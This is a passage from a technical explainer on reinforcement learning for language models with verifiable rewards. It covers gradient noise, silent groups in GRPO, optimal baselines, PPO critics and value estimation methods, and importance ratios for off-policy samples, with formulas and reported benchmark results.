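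The effect of the first division is easy to calculate. Let g<sup>+</sup> be the average of g over correct answers and g<sup>−</sup> the average over wrong ones. The expected gradient for a prompt with pass rate p is

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-p)\,g] = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)), which is 5 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) derives this square-root form for GRPO.

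Estimating the baseline from the group loses little accuracy unless the group is small. If the length of g is unrelated to the reward and the true gradient is small compared with the noise, Han and Hu's variance formula implies that a group of G answers is about as good as G − 1 answers with the exact pass rate as the baseline. The loss is equivalent to discarding half the sample at G = 2, a quarter at G = 4 and 6% at G = 16. For small groups, *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines the mean reward for the prompt with the mean across all prompts in the batch. This pulls extreme group means towards the batch mean, and it gave less noisy updates and steadier training than the plain group mean.

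### When all the rewards in a group agree

If all G answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The group is then silent, meaning that it contributes nothing to the update. With independent answers this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate p | G = 4 | G = 16 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 19% | almost 0% |
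| 0.01 | 96% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 98% | 60% |

At a pass rate of p = 0.01 and a group size of G = 16, the model has to write about 108 answers on average for each group that contributes to the gradient. By symmetry, the figures are the same for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.99.

Silent groups are a matter of chance, and more sampling eventually produces a group with mixed rewards. But the expected gradient itself also shrinks when the reward barely varies, as the factor p(1 − p) shows for rewards of 0 and 1. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version for any bounded reward. The length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most

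$$6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \text{STD}(R)^{2/3}$$

where L is the length of the answer, γ measures how strongly the logits react to the weights, and STD(R) is the standard deviation of the reward. The bound holds even if the average reward is far from the best possible.

Razin and colleagues then looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts where the reward was low and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved the model on them. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output didn't solve the problem. Nor did the Adam optimiser, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and these prompts still contribute almost nothing to it.

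Imitating good answers before reinforcement learning did work. On some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. These models are tiny by current standards, but the theorem applies to any model that turns logits into probabilities with a softmax.

### Filtering prompts and enlarging groups

One response to silent groups is to train on fewer prompts. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a public set of competition problems and removed those their model always or never solved. They then favoured problems with pass rates near 0.5 among the remaining 4,853. Another option, mentioned in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), is to sample prompts in proportion to the variance of their rewards. Both methods leave out the hardest problems, at least until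 the model improves.

Dynamic sampling, from the GRPO variant DAPO, instead discards silent groups after generation and draws new ones until the batch is full. With RLOO or Dr. GRPO advantages, this changes the size of the expected update but not its direction, because the discarded groups would have added zero. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes a rise in accuracy from 0.847 to 0.913 on the Countdown number puzzle to dynamic sampling, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the discarded answers.

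In a larger group, the answers are less likely to all get the same reward, which would leave no gradient. BroRL (Li, Wang and colleagues) raises the group size from 16 to 512, which cuts the chance of this from 85% to 0.6% at a pass rate of 0.01. But a larger group doesn't raise the pass rate, so 512 answers contain about five correct ones on average, whether they form one group or 32 groups of 16. By the G − 1 rule, merging the 32 groups into one lowers the total noise variance by only about 6%.

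Li, Wang and colleagues found much the same in training. They compared groups of 8 and 16 answers, with the total fixed at 1,024 or 2,048 per update, and the learning curves and gradient lengths were similar. But their filtered problems rarely produced groups whose answers all earned the same reward, so the result may not hold for very hard prompts.

### Measured noise

The clearest measurements of the noise scale come from simulated control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could average about two million episodes to get a nearly exact gradient. When they lengthened the episodes from 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 on a pendulum task and from 144 to 4,032 on a robot running task. This 40-fold increase in length raised the noise scale 41-fold on the first task and 28-fold on the second, close to the linear growth in the coin-flip example.

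He, Luo and colleagues sampled 128 answers to one maths question from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. For each answer, they computed the gradient for some of the weights in the last layer and measured its squared distance from the mean gradient. This squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

The noise can be measured indirectly from the length of the batch gradient, because averaging over two million long answers from a large model at every step is impractical. The expected squared length is the squared signal plus σ²/B, where B is the number of answers in the batch. Doubling B therefore multiplies the length by about 1/√2, or 0.707, if noise dominates, and barely changes it if the signal dominates.

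Li, Wang and colleagues recorded the length of the gradient estimate while training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO, in groups of 8 answers. As the batch size B grew from 512 to 8,192 answers per update, the length fell as B<sup>−0.468</sup>, compared with B<sup>−0.5</sup> for pure noise. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 answers multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with about 0.707 for pure noise.

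That last figure allows a rough estimate of the noise scale. Solving

$$0.823^2 = \frac{1 + \nu/32{,}768}{1 + \nu/16{,}384}$$

gives ν ≈ 30,000 answers. The same ν predicts an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. By the cosine formula, an update from 1,024 answers would then have a cosine of only about 0.18 with the true gradient. The estimate is crude, since runs with different batch sizes produce different models, and the formula doesn't fit the same team's PPO runs, where the decline flattened more abruptly. Even so, the gradient in an ordinary batch was probably mostly noise.

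Training still works because the noise partly cancels over many small updates while the signal accumulates. In these runs, the model learned about equally well per answer with batches of 512 to 8,192 answers, as long as the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets the learning rate from the estimated signal-to-noise ratio, which improved results on Qwen3-4B-Base.

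Sometimes the noise is so large that it appears to make training collapse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Models trained with group-mean baselines learned well for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly grew and their scores collapsed. The measured variance of the gradient was high before the surge, and a less noisy baseline prevented the collapse. Both findings fit the explanation that noise caused it.

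### Less noise from the same answers

Giving long answers less weight should help if their gradients are noisier. If two answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens have gradients with variances proportional to their lengths, averaging the gradients equally gives a variance proportional to 625, while weighting each by the inverse of its length gives 400. He, Luo and colleagues use weights of this kind, scaled so that their sum is constant. Averaged over four combinations of task and model size, their method scored 0.691, compared with 0.680 for GRPO, which divides by length, and 0.662 for Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant. So the division by length, which Liu, Chen and colleagues removed as a source of bias, also reduced noise.

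He, Luo and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, but the proof assumes that answers of every length have the same expected gradient. This assumption is doubtful when, for example, long answers are more often wrong.

The baseline offers another way to reduce noise. The variance depends on b through the average of (R − b)²‖g‖², which is smallest at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\|g\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|g\|^2\right]}$$

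The best baseline is the mean reward with extra weight on answers whose gradients are long. It equals the ordinary mean if gradient length is unrelated to the reward, as in the coin-flip example. Suppose the pass rate is 0.3 and wrong answers have three times the squared gradient length of correct ones. The best baseline is then 0.125, and using it instead of the mean reward of 0.3 lowers the average of (R − b)²‖g‖² by 22%. Han and Hu suspect that the mean reward is often far from optimal in language models, since both gradient length and reward tend to vary with the length of the answer.

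The baseline b* depends on ‖g‖ for every answer, so computing it first would normally require a second backward pass, the compute-heavy step that produces gradients. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second pass by summing R·g and g separately in one pass, then subtracting b* times the second sum from the first.

Li, Xu and colleagues approximate the gradient length from the token probabilities instead. For a token y<sub>t</sub>, their measure is

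$$w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_{v} \pi(v)^2$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0.5 for a coin flip and 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99 when only one other token is possible. Their baseline at position t is the group's mean reward, with each answer weighted by its total w up to that point. Different positions in the same answer can therefore have different advantages, without a learned critic. The weights also mean that including an answer's own reward no longer just rescales the gradient, so a bias of order 1/G remains.

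In their experiments, groups of 4 with this token-level baseline did about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens in total. With groups of 16, its best score during training on the 2025 AIME maths competition was 30.3%, compared with 25.3% for GRPO. A single weighted baseline for the whole answer reached 30.1%, so most of the gain on that test came from the weighting. The token-level baseline helped more on the 2024 competition, where it scored 37.3%, compared with 33.1% for the single weighted baseline and 31.4% for GRPO.

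Li, Xu and colleagues also found that answers of equal length can have very different totals of w, and that a longer answer can have a lower total than a shorter one in the same group. This partly conflicts with the measurements of He, Luo and colleagues, but they measured actual gradients, while the total of w only reflects how uncertain the tokens were. Length may predict the noise well on average but poorly for individual answers.

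Training can also be concentrated on the uncertain tokens, where the model makes real choices. In the earlier example with 100 coin flips and 900 nearly certain tokens, ignoring the 900 would remove only about a quarter of the noise, because their gradients are already small. It would also bias the gradient estimate if one of them mattered.

Some evidence suggests that uncertain tokens can decide the result. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to process the extra digits, because an error at any of them made the final answer wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, certainty at those tokens was 0.33 lower than elsewhere for a model trained on up to three digits, and 0.13 lower for one trained on up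 to seven. Vassoyan and colleagues kept all tokens in the update but weakened the penalty for diverging from the pretrained model where that model was less certain. This clearly beat the standard penalty on eight-digit sums. Such tokens are easy to find in arithmetic with a fixed layout, but in open-ended reasoning a token can be uncertain merely because several wordings are equally good.

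## Can a second network learn the value of an unfinished answer?

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict prefix values, which could give each step separate credit. In the running maths problem, a perfect critic's prediction would rise after the plus sign and fall after the minus, so a single answer would be enough to evaluate the sign it used. A method with only final rewards has to average over many complete answers to determine which sign is better.

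### How PPO trains a critic

In PPO, the critic usually starts as a copy of a language model whose last layer, which scores 128,000 tokens, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. One pass over a finished 1,000-token answer then gives a prediction of the final reward at each prefix. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the reward the answer received.

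Every prefix of a correct answer therefore has a target of 1, even a prefix that ends just after a mistake. With enough data this would do no harm, because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the targets. If 1,000 answers began with the same prefix and 600 of them were correct, the critic would learn to predict 0.6. But most prefixes occur in only one answer, so the critic has to estimate the mean from similar prefixes in other answers, each with a target of 0 or 1.

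The second network, called the critic, also requires a lot of memory and computation. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per weight. PPO also has to run the critic on every answer and then train it. *Le Critique* (2026) gives these demands as one reason the field moved to methods such as GRPO, which also often perform better when the critic fits badly.

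### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages by a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). Without discounting, it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here δ<sub>t</sub> is the change in predicted success when the model appends token t. At the last token, the actual reward replaces the next prediction. With λ = 0, a token gets credit only for its own step. With λ = 1, all later steps also count in full, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is R − V(s<sub>t</sub>).

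Suppose an answer contains the wrong minus sign, corrects it 50 tokens later, and reaches the right result after another 50 tokens. The true values are 0.6 before the minus, 0.18 after it, 0.9 after the correction and 1 at the end. A perfect critic would give these advantages:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong minus sign | −0.42 | −0.36 | +0.40 |
| The correction | +0.72 | +0.73 | +0.82 |

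With λ = 1, training rewards the mistaken minus sign in this answer, though less than the correction. Over many answers, the minus sign's credit still averages −0.42, because most answers that contain it fail. A low λ gives the right credit from a single answer, provided the critic's estimates are accurate.

If the critic is wrong, λ = 1 is the safe choice, because V(s<sub>t</sub>) then serves only as a baseline. With a lower λ, errors in the critic's predictions for later states also enter the advantage and bias the gradient.

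The usual setting of λ = 0.95 comes from games and simulated robots. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that 0.95<sup>100</sup> is about 0.006, so the actual outcome has almost no weight 100 tokens before the end. Early in a 1,000-token answer, the advantages consist almost entirely of the critic's predictions. VAPO therefore sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl) for an answer of l tokens, with α = 0.05. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, and the weights add up to about 5% of the answer's length. Even so, the final step has a weight of about 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> at the first token, so the early tokens still depend on the critic.

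### Restarting from a prefix

A language model can continue from any saved prefix as often as needed, and the share of correct continuations is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value. More continuations make the estimate more precise but take more compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this method to check a PPO critic for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03, and treated the resulting estimate as the true value.

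At first, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, but the share rose to 65% during training. In another test, the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of the training it did little better than chance. Explained variance, a standard diagnostic, didn't reveal these problems. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, but a critic can do that largely by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps on the same problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for memorisation to work, while later steps vary too much.

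VinePPO, their own method, drops the critic and uses restarts during training:

1. Sample an answer and split it into reasoning steps.
2. From the start of each step, sample nine continuations and average their rewards.
3. Give every token in a step the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it.

The continuations serve only to estimate values, not to train the model. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the truth. That is surprisingly good for nine samples, because if the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which both miss by more than 0.05. Most prefixes in these answers must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, where a few samples are enough.

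For a 1,000-token answer with ten equal steps, the restarts generate about 50,000 extra tokens. A VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration with the 7B model and up to five times as long with the 1.1B RhoMath model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, with 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time for the 7B model, and 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time for the 1.1B model.

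Restarting takes many more tokens when answers are longer. If the steps stay at 100 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has 100 restart points, with an average of about 5,000 tokens left to write from each. Nine continuations from each point come to about 4.5 million tokens, so an answer ten times as long needs roughly 90 times as many tokens.

### Is a critic better than the group average?

A group average gives every prefix of an answer the same value, so a critic that is no more accurate isn't worth the extra computation. Chen, Dong and colleagues built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to compare the two. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained a critic on its answers, and tested the critic on about 5,000 prefixes from new problems. The critic's mean absolute error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 answers to the same problem. The two sets of estimates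 were nearly identical, so the critic had in effect learned the pass rate of each problem. When they tested it on the same answers it had trained on, its error fell only to 0.152.

The reference values came from 20 continuations per prefix and had a standard error of up to 0.11, so even perfect predictions would have shown some error, and a gap of 0.003 means little.

Chen, Dong and colleagues propose two remedies that reuse the answers already in the group. One of them, Numca, treats two prefixes as the same state if they contain the same numbers. For example, two half-finished solutions that have both produced 12 and 35 share one table entry, however they are worded, and the entry's value is the average reward of all answers that reached it. This restores some of the merging of states that a table needs. Numca lowered the error to 0.136 on problems with many intermediate numbers, but it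 did no better than the group average on science questions.

Hista replaces the numbers with the model's internal representations of the text. To compare two prefixes, it matches each vector in the longer one with the closest vector in the other and adds up the distances. It estimates a prefix's value by averaging the final rewards of its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones. Across five subject areas with a 3-billion-parameter model, Hista's errors ranged from 0.119 to 0.173, compared with 0.144 to 0.198 for the critic. Hista was about as accurate as sampling two fresh continuations from each prefix, but less accurate than sampling three.

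Better value estimates improved most of the models only slightly. Adding Hista to DAPO raised average maths scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points on five Qwen2.5 base models and lowered them by 0.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B.

### Why the predictions come out flat

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found the same fault within single answers. The values they measured with repeated continuations jumped at certain steps, while the critic's predictions hardly moved. They trace this partly to the loss. With the same target R at every position, the average squared error over an answer splits into two parts:

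$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

where Var(v) is the variance of the predictions within the answer and v̄ is the average prediction. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. Take a correct answer with a true value of 0.3 in its first half and 0.9 in its second. Predicting exactly those values gives an average squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.6 throughout gives 0.16.

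This penalty can't be the full explanation, because accurate values still have a lower average error over many answers. Suppose every answer starts with a value of 0.3, and halfway through, the value rises to 0.9 for a quarter of the answers and drops to 0.1 for the rest. The true values then have an average squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for a constant prediction of 0.3. With unlimited data, a flexible enough critic would learn this change. The penalty matters when each prefix appears only once in the training data, because real differences in value are then hard to distinguish from noise.

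Li, Yan and colleagues identify repetition as the other cause. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so they produce almost the same update, and 1,000 targets from one answer carry far less information than 1,000 independent targets would. They therefore applied the loss at only three widely spaced positions per answer. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this reduced the squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through the answers, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. It also improved the trained models.

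### Can one forward pass express the value?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose a more fundamental explanation in *Bringing Value Models Back*. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the value of unfinished answers from one fixed model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The larger critics were no more reliable than the smaller ones, and results at every size varied sharply from seed to seed.

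Their explanation comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require:

1. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input. Its hardest members, the P-complete problems, probably require many steps in sequence.
2. For some decision processes, computing the value of a state is P-complete.
3. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. With limited numerical precision, everything it can compute falls in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which most researchers believe is smaller than P.
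4. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can compute all such values in one pass, even if its layers are made wider. A transformer that writes out its reasoning first can do more steps in sequence, which removes this limit.

The GenAC method uses a critic that writes a short assessment of the partial answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. This critic's error fell as the model grew and was lower than a standard critic's at every size. On the main dataset, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the standard critic. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard critic and 12.5% by chance.

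The theorem is much weaker evidence than these measurements. It concerns exact values in the worst case as inputs grow without limit, while training needs only approximate values for answers of limited length from one particular model. Nobody has shown that computing these approximations is P-complete. A prefix also contains the model's working so far, so part of the sequential computation is already done.

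Improving a critic that still uses a single pass tests the limit's role more directly. Li, Yan and colleagues changed only where the loss applied and got clearly better values. The TPPO critic, described below, also improved on the standard one by adding up its outputs along the answer, which is itself a TC<sup>0</sup> operation. Neither improvement can come from exceeding the limit, so at least part of the problem lies in training. Shan and colleagues claim only that limited expressiveness is part of the difficulty.

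The generative critic's prompt also included the size of the model it was judging and that model's recent average reward, which the standard critic didn't have. Without these hints, the generative critic's error rose from 0.051 to 0.058 in a separate test, still below the standard critic's 0.067. GPT-5, which received the hints but no training for the task, had an error of 0.129. The value is the chance that one particular, weaker model will succeed, so being good at maths isn't enough to estimate it.

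Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six maths tests after reinforcement learning with GenAC, compared with 50.2% with GRPO. Each GenAC iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as a standard PPO iteration.

### Critics that beat the group average

The strongest results for standard critics come from fixing how they start and what they learn from. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) investigated why PPO made a 32-billion-parameter model worse at competition maths. As is common, they had started the critic from a reward model, which scores finished answers. A reward model gives early prefixes low scores because they look incomplete, so the predicted value rises as the answer gets longer. Nearly every step then looks like progress, and early tokens receive more of this false credit than late ones. The model's answers became much shorter, and it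 lost the long reasoning that the problems required.

The VC-PPO method makes two changes. Before the main training, it trains the critic on answers from the fixed starting model until the critic's predictions settle. It also sets λ to 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the advantages. With these settings, the critic learns from actual rewards at every position, while the policy still gets less noisy advantages.

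With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME competition, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. When VC-PPO also used λ = 1 for the advantages, making the critic only a baseline, it scored 29.4%, below GRPO. Its gain over GRPO therefore depended on bootstrapping from the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues had found λ = 1 best for chat and summaries. The careful pretraining of VC-PPO's critic may explain the difference, since bootstrapping helps only if the critic's predictions are good.

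VAPO adds the length-dependent λ and four changes unrelated to the critic. It scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO with the same base model. The score fell to 11% without the critic's pretraining and to 33% without the separate λ settings. But some of the ten-point lead is unrelated to the critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do. Without this imitation, VAPO scored 54%.

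Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed the form of the prediction. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by a simple ratio:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

In the running example, the plus sign raises the value from 0.6 to 0.78, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 3.55, a factor of 2.36. The same factor appears in the continuations from the prefix before the plus sign: 91% of those that end correctly begin with the plus, compared with 38.5% of those that fail. The logarithms of these factors add, so the TPPO critic outputs one number per token, sums the numbers up to the current position, and converts the total into a probability, without needing extra samples or labels.

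On Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9% on seven maths tests, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO. However, with the model held fixed, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of value changes correctly only 52.7% of the time, slightly better than chance, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss.

Better credit for individual steps therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. Part of the gain may come from keeping predictions between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can predict 1.1 for a correct answer, which at λ = 1 gives that answer a negative advantage and penalises it. A standard critic with bounded outputs and TPPO's loss improved on plain PPO, though less than TPPO did.

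*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) also limits predictions to the range of possible rewards. It uses plain final rewards as targets and a length-dependent λ. With one answer per prompt, the method matched or beat a group-based method on models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The critic can also use the reference answer, which is hidden from the policy. This causes no bias, because the reference answer doesn't depend on which token the model picks next.

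A good critic can replace the answer checker for a while. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic from an ordinary PPO run, freezes it, calibrates its predictions, and continues training with those predictions as the only reward. The predictions were close enough to the true probability of success for this to work, even over the later part of an answer, where Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the largest errors. The paper therefore attributes the instability of critics to faulty optimisation.

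### What separates the settings

The comparisons conflict even when the methods have the same name:

| Critic method | Who ran it | Model | Critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | Yuan, Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.8% | 38.9% (GRPO) |
| VC-PPO | Shan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.4% | 50.2% (GRPO) |
| VAPO | Yue, Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 60% | 50% (DAPO) |
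| VAPO | Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | 38.5% (GRPO) |

The 32B rows are AIME scores and the others are averages over several maths tests, so scores can be compared only within a row. Both methods led by ten points in the original work and by almost nothing in the reruns, which used smaller models and different data.

A method's apparent advantage also depends on the strength of the comparison run. Shan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. Shan and colleagues' model scored 87.2% on MATH-500 and 26.5% on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues' scored 79.6% and 19.7%. TPPO scored 85.4% and 25.8%, slightly below the better GRPO run. This doesn't show that TPPO is no better than GRPO, because the training data and settings differed, and such differences can affect scores as much as the choice of method.

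Wei and colleagues varied the batch size systematically in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on small control tasks. Their explanation extends the cosine formula for noisy gradients to estimates with a bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here ν is the noise scale, B is the number of episodes in the batch, and c is the cosine of the angle between the estimate's average direction and the true gradient. An unbiased method has c = 1. A critic usually lowers ν, but its bias can also lower c, and a larger batch can't correct that bias.

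Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while a group average gives c = 1 and ν = 10,000. With 256 episodes, the expected cosine is 0.36 for the critic's update and 0.16 for the group average's. The two are equal at 15,000 episodes, and the group average is better beyond that.

The runs followed this pattern. On maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO began to outperform a critic with heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) at a batch size of 1,024 answers. With α = 1.5, which gives the actual outcome a weight of about one half even at the first token, GRPO matched the critic from 256 answers but never outperformed it. VAPO's setting of α = 0.05 relies on the critic more than any setting in these runs, but VAPO used only 512 answers per update, and a critic helps more with smaller batches.

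Longer tasks also favour critics. On a simulated running task with five steps, GRPO led at batch sizes of 16 and above, but with 200 steps, the two critics with lighter bootstrapping still led at 65,536 episodes. When a language model worked in a computer terminal over many turns, the critic led until the largest batch, 2,048 episodes, where the methods tied.

Even under favorable conditions, including access to the reference answer, the critics in these language-model runs justified their extra computation only at small batch sizes. With a larger batch, GRPO reached the same accuracy using less total computation.

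## What goes wrong when the samples come from a slightly different model?

A batch of several thousand long answers reduces the noise in the gradient, but generating it takes so long that most training programs split it into smaller parts and use each part for a separate update. From the second update on, the answers come from an older version of the model, so the average of R·g over them no longer estimates the current model's policy gradient.

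### Where the mismatch comes from

Generation and training can also overlap. A long answer can take minutes to generate, and a graphics processor (GPU) runs efficiently only when it generates many answers at once. As the short answers finish, the GPU has fewer left to generate, and the training step has to wait for the longest. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) avoided this wait by running generation and training side by side. The system sends new weights to the generating GPUs after every update, even in the middle of an answer, so the start of an answer can come from an older model than its end. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same reward about twice as fast this way as when the GPUs alternated between the two jobs.

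Rounding is one reason the generation and training software disagree about a token's probability. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Training software processes all the tokens of an answer at once, while generation software processes them one at a time, so the two add numbers in different orders. Generation software also often uses fewer bits per number to save time.

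The differences can be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A small rounding difference can change which experts process a token.

### The ratio for a whole answer

Let μ be the sampler, meaning the model and software that produced the answers. Multiplying and dividing by μ turns an average over the current model's answers into an average over the sampler's:

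$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R\,g = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,R\,g = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,R\,g], \qquad w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the importance ratio of token t, and w is the ratio for the whole answer. The correction is exact as long as the sampler can produce every answer that the current model can.

The difficulty is that the weights become very unequal. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted answers a batch is worth:

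$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of four. If the weights are instead 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective sample size falls to about 1.2, and the gradient estimate is roughly as noisy as one from a single answer.

Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation s. The logarithm of w is a sum of T such terms, so its standard deviation is s√T and its distribution is close to normal. The average of w over the sampler's answers is always 1, because the weighted probabilities add up to the current model's probabilities. For a variable with a normally distributed logarithm and a mean of 1, the average of w² is exp(s²T). In a large batch of B answers, this gives

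$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{B} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-s^2 T}$$

With s = 0.05, the two models typically disagree about a token's probability by about 5%. At 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is then 8% of the batch, so 1,024 answers are equivalent to about 84 from the current model. At 10,000 tokens, it is about 10<sup>-11</sup> of the batch. One answer would dominate any batch of practical size, and matching a single answer from the current model would take about 70 billion samples.

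The vocabulary size still doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of samples needed now grows exponentially with length, as it did for value tables. Keeping the effective sample size at 37% requires s = 1/√T, which is 0.032 at 1,000 tokens and 0.01 at 10,000.

Real tokens don't fit the assumption exactly. Many are almost certain under both models and have ratios very close to 1. But the errors may all be in the same direction, which is much worse than independent variation. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularized Score Centering* that if every log-ratio is at most r, the ratio for an answer of T tokens can reach e<sup>rT</sup>. For r = 0.05 and 1,000 tokens, that is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

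Huang and colleagues measured the effective sample size when the weights were up to date and only the software differed. It was about 100% of the batch for maths answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and 55% for tool-using answers of up to 12,288 tokens. If all the tool-using answers had the maximum length, 55% would correspond to s = 0.007, so disagreements of less than 1% per token can reduce the effective sample size by nearly half.

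### Cheaper ratios and the bias each accepts

PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio r<sub>t</sub>. This ignores how likely the current model was to write the prefix, and it evaluates the token using the sampler's continuation. Zheng and colleagues justify this as an approximation for when the two models differ only slightly. If r<sub>t</sub> = 1 + δ<sub>t</sub>, the product of all the ratios is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δ<sub>t</sub>. Over 1,000 tokens, the approximation is close when every δ<sub>t</sub> is 0.0001 (1.100, compared with a true product of 1.105) but far off when every δ<sub>t</sub> is 0.005 (6, compared with 147).

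PPO also clips the ratio, using the objective

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The token's gradient becomes zero once r<sub>t</sub> rises above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when it is negative. With ε = 0.2, a successful answer can raise a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.48, but from 0.001 to only 0.0012. Clipping keeps the model close to the sampler, but tokens whose probability has already moved far in the rewarded direction no longer contribute to the gradient.

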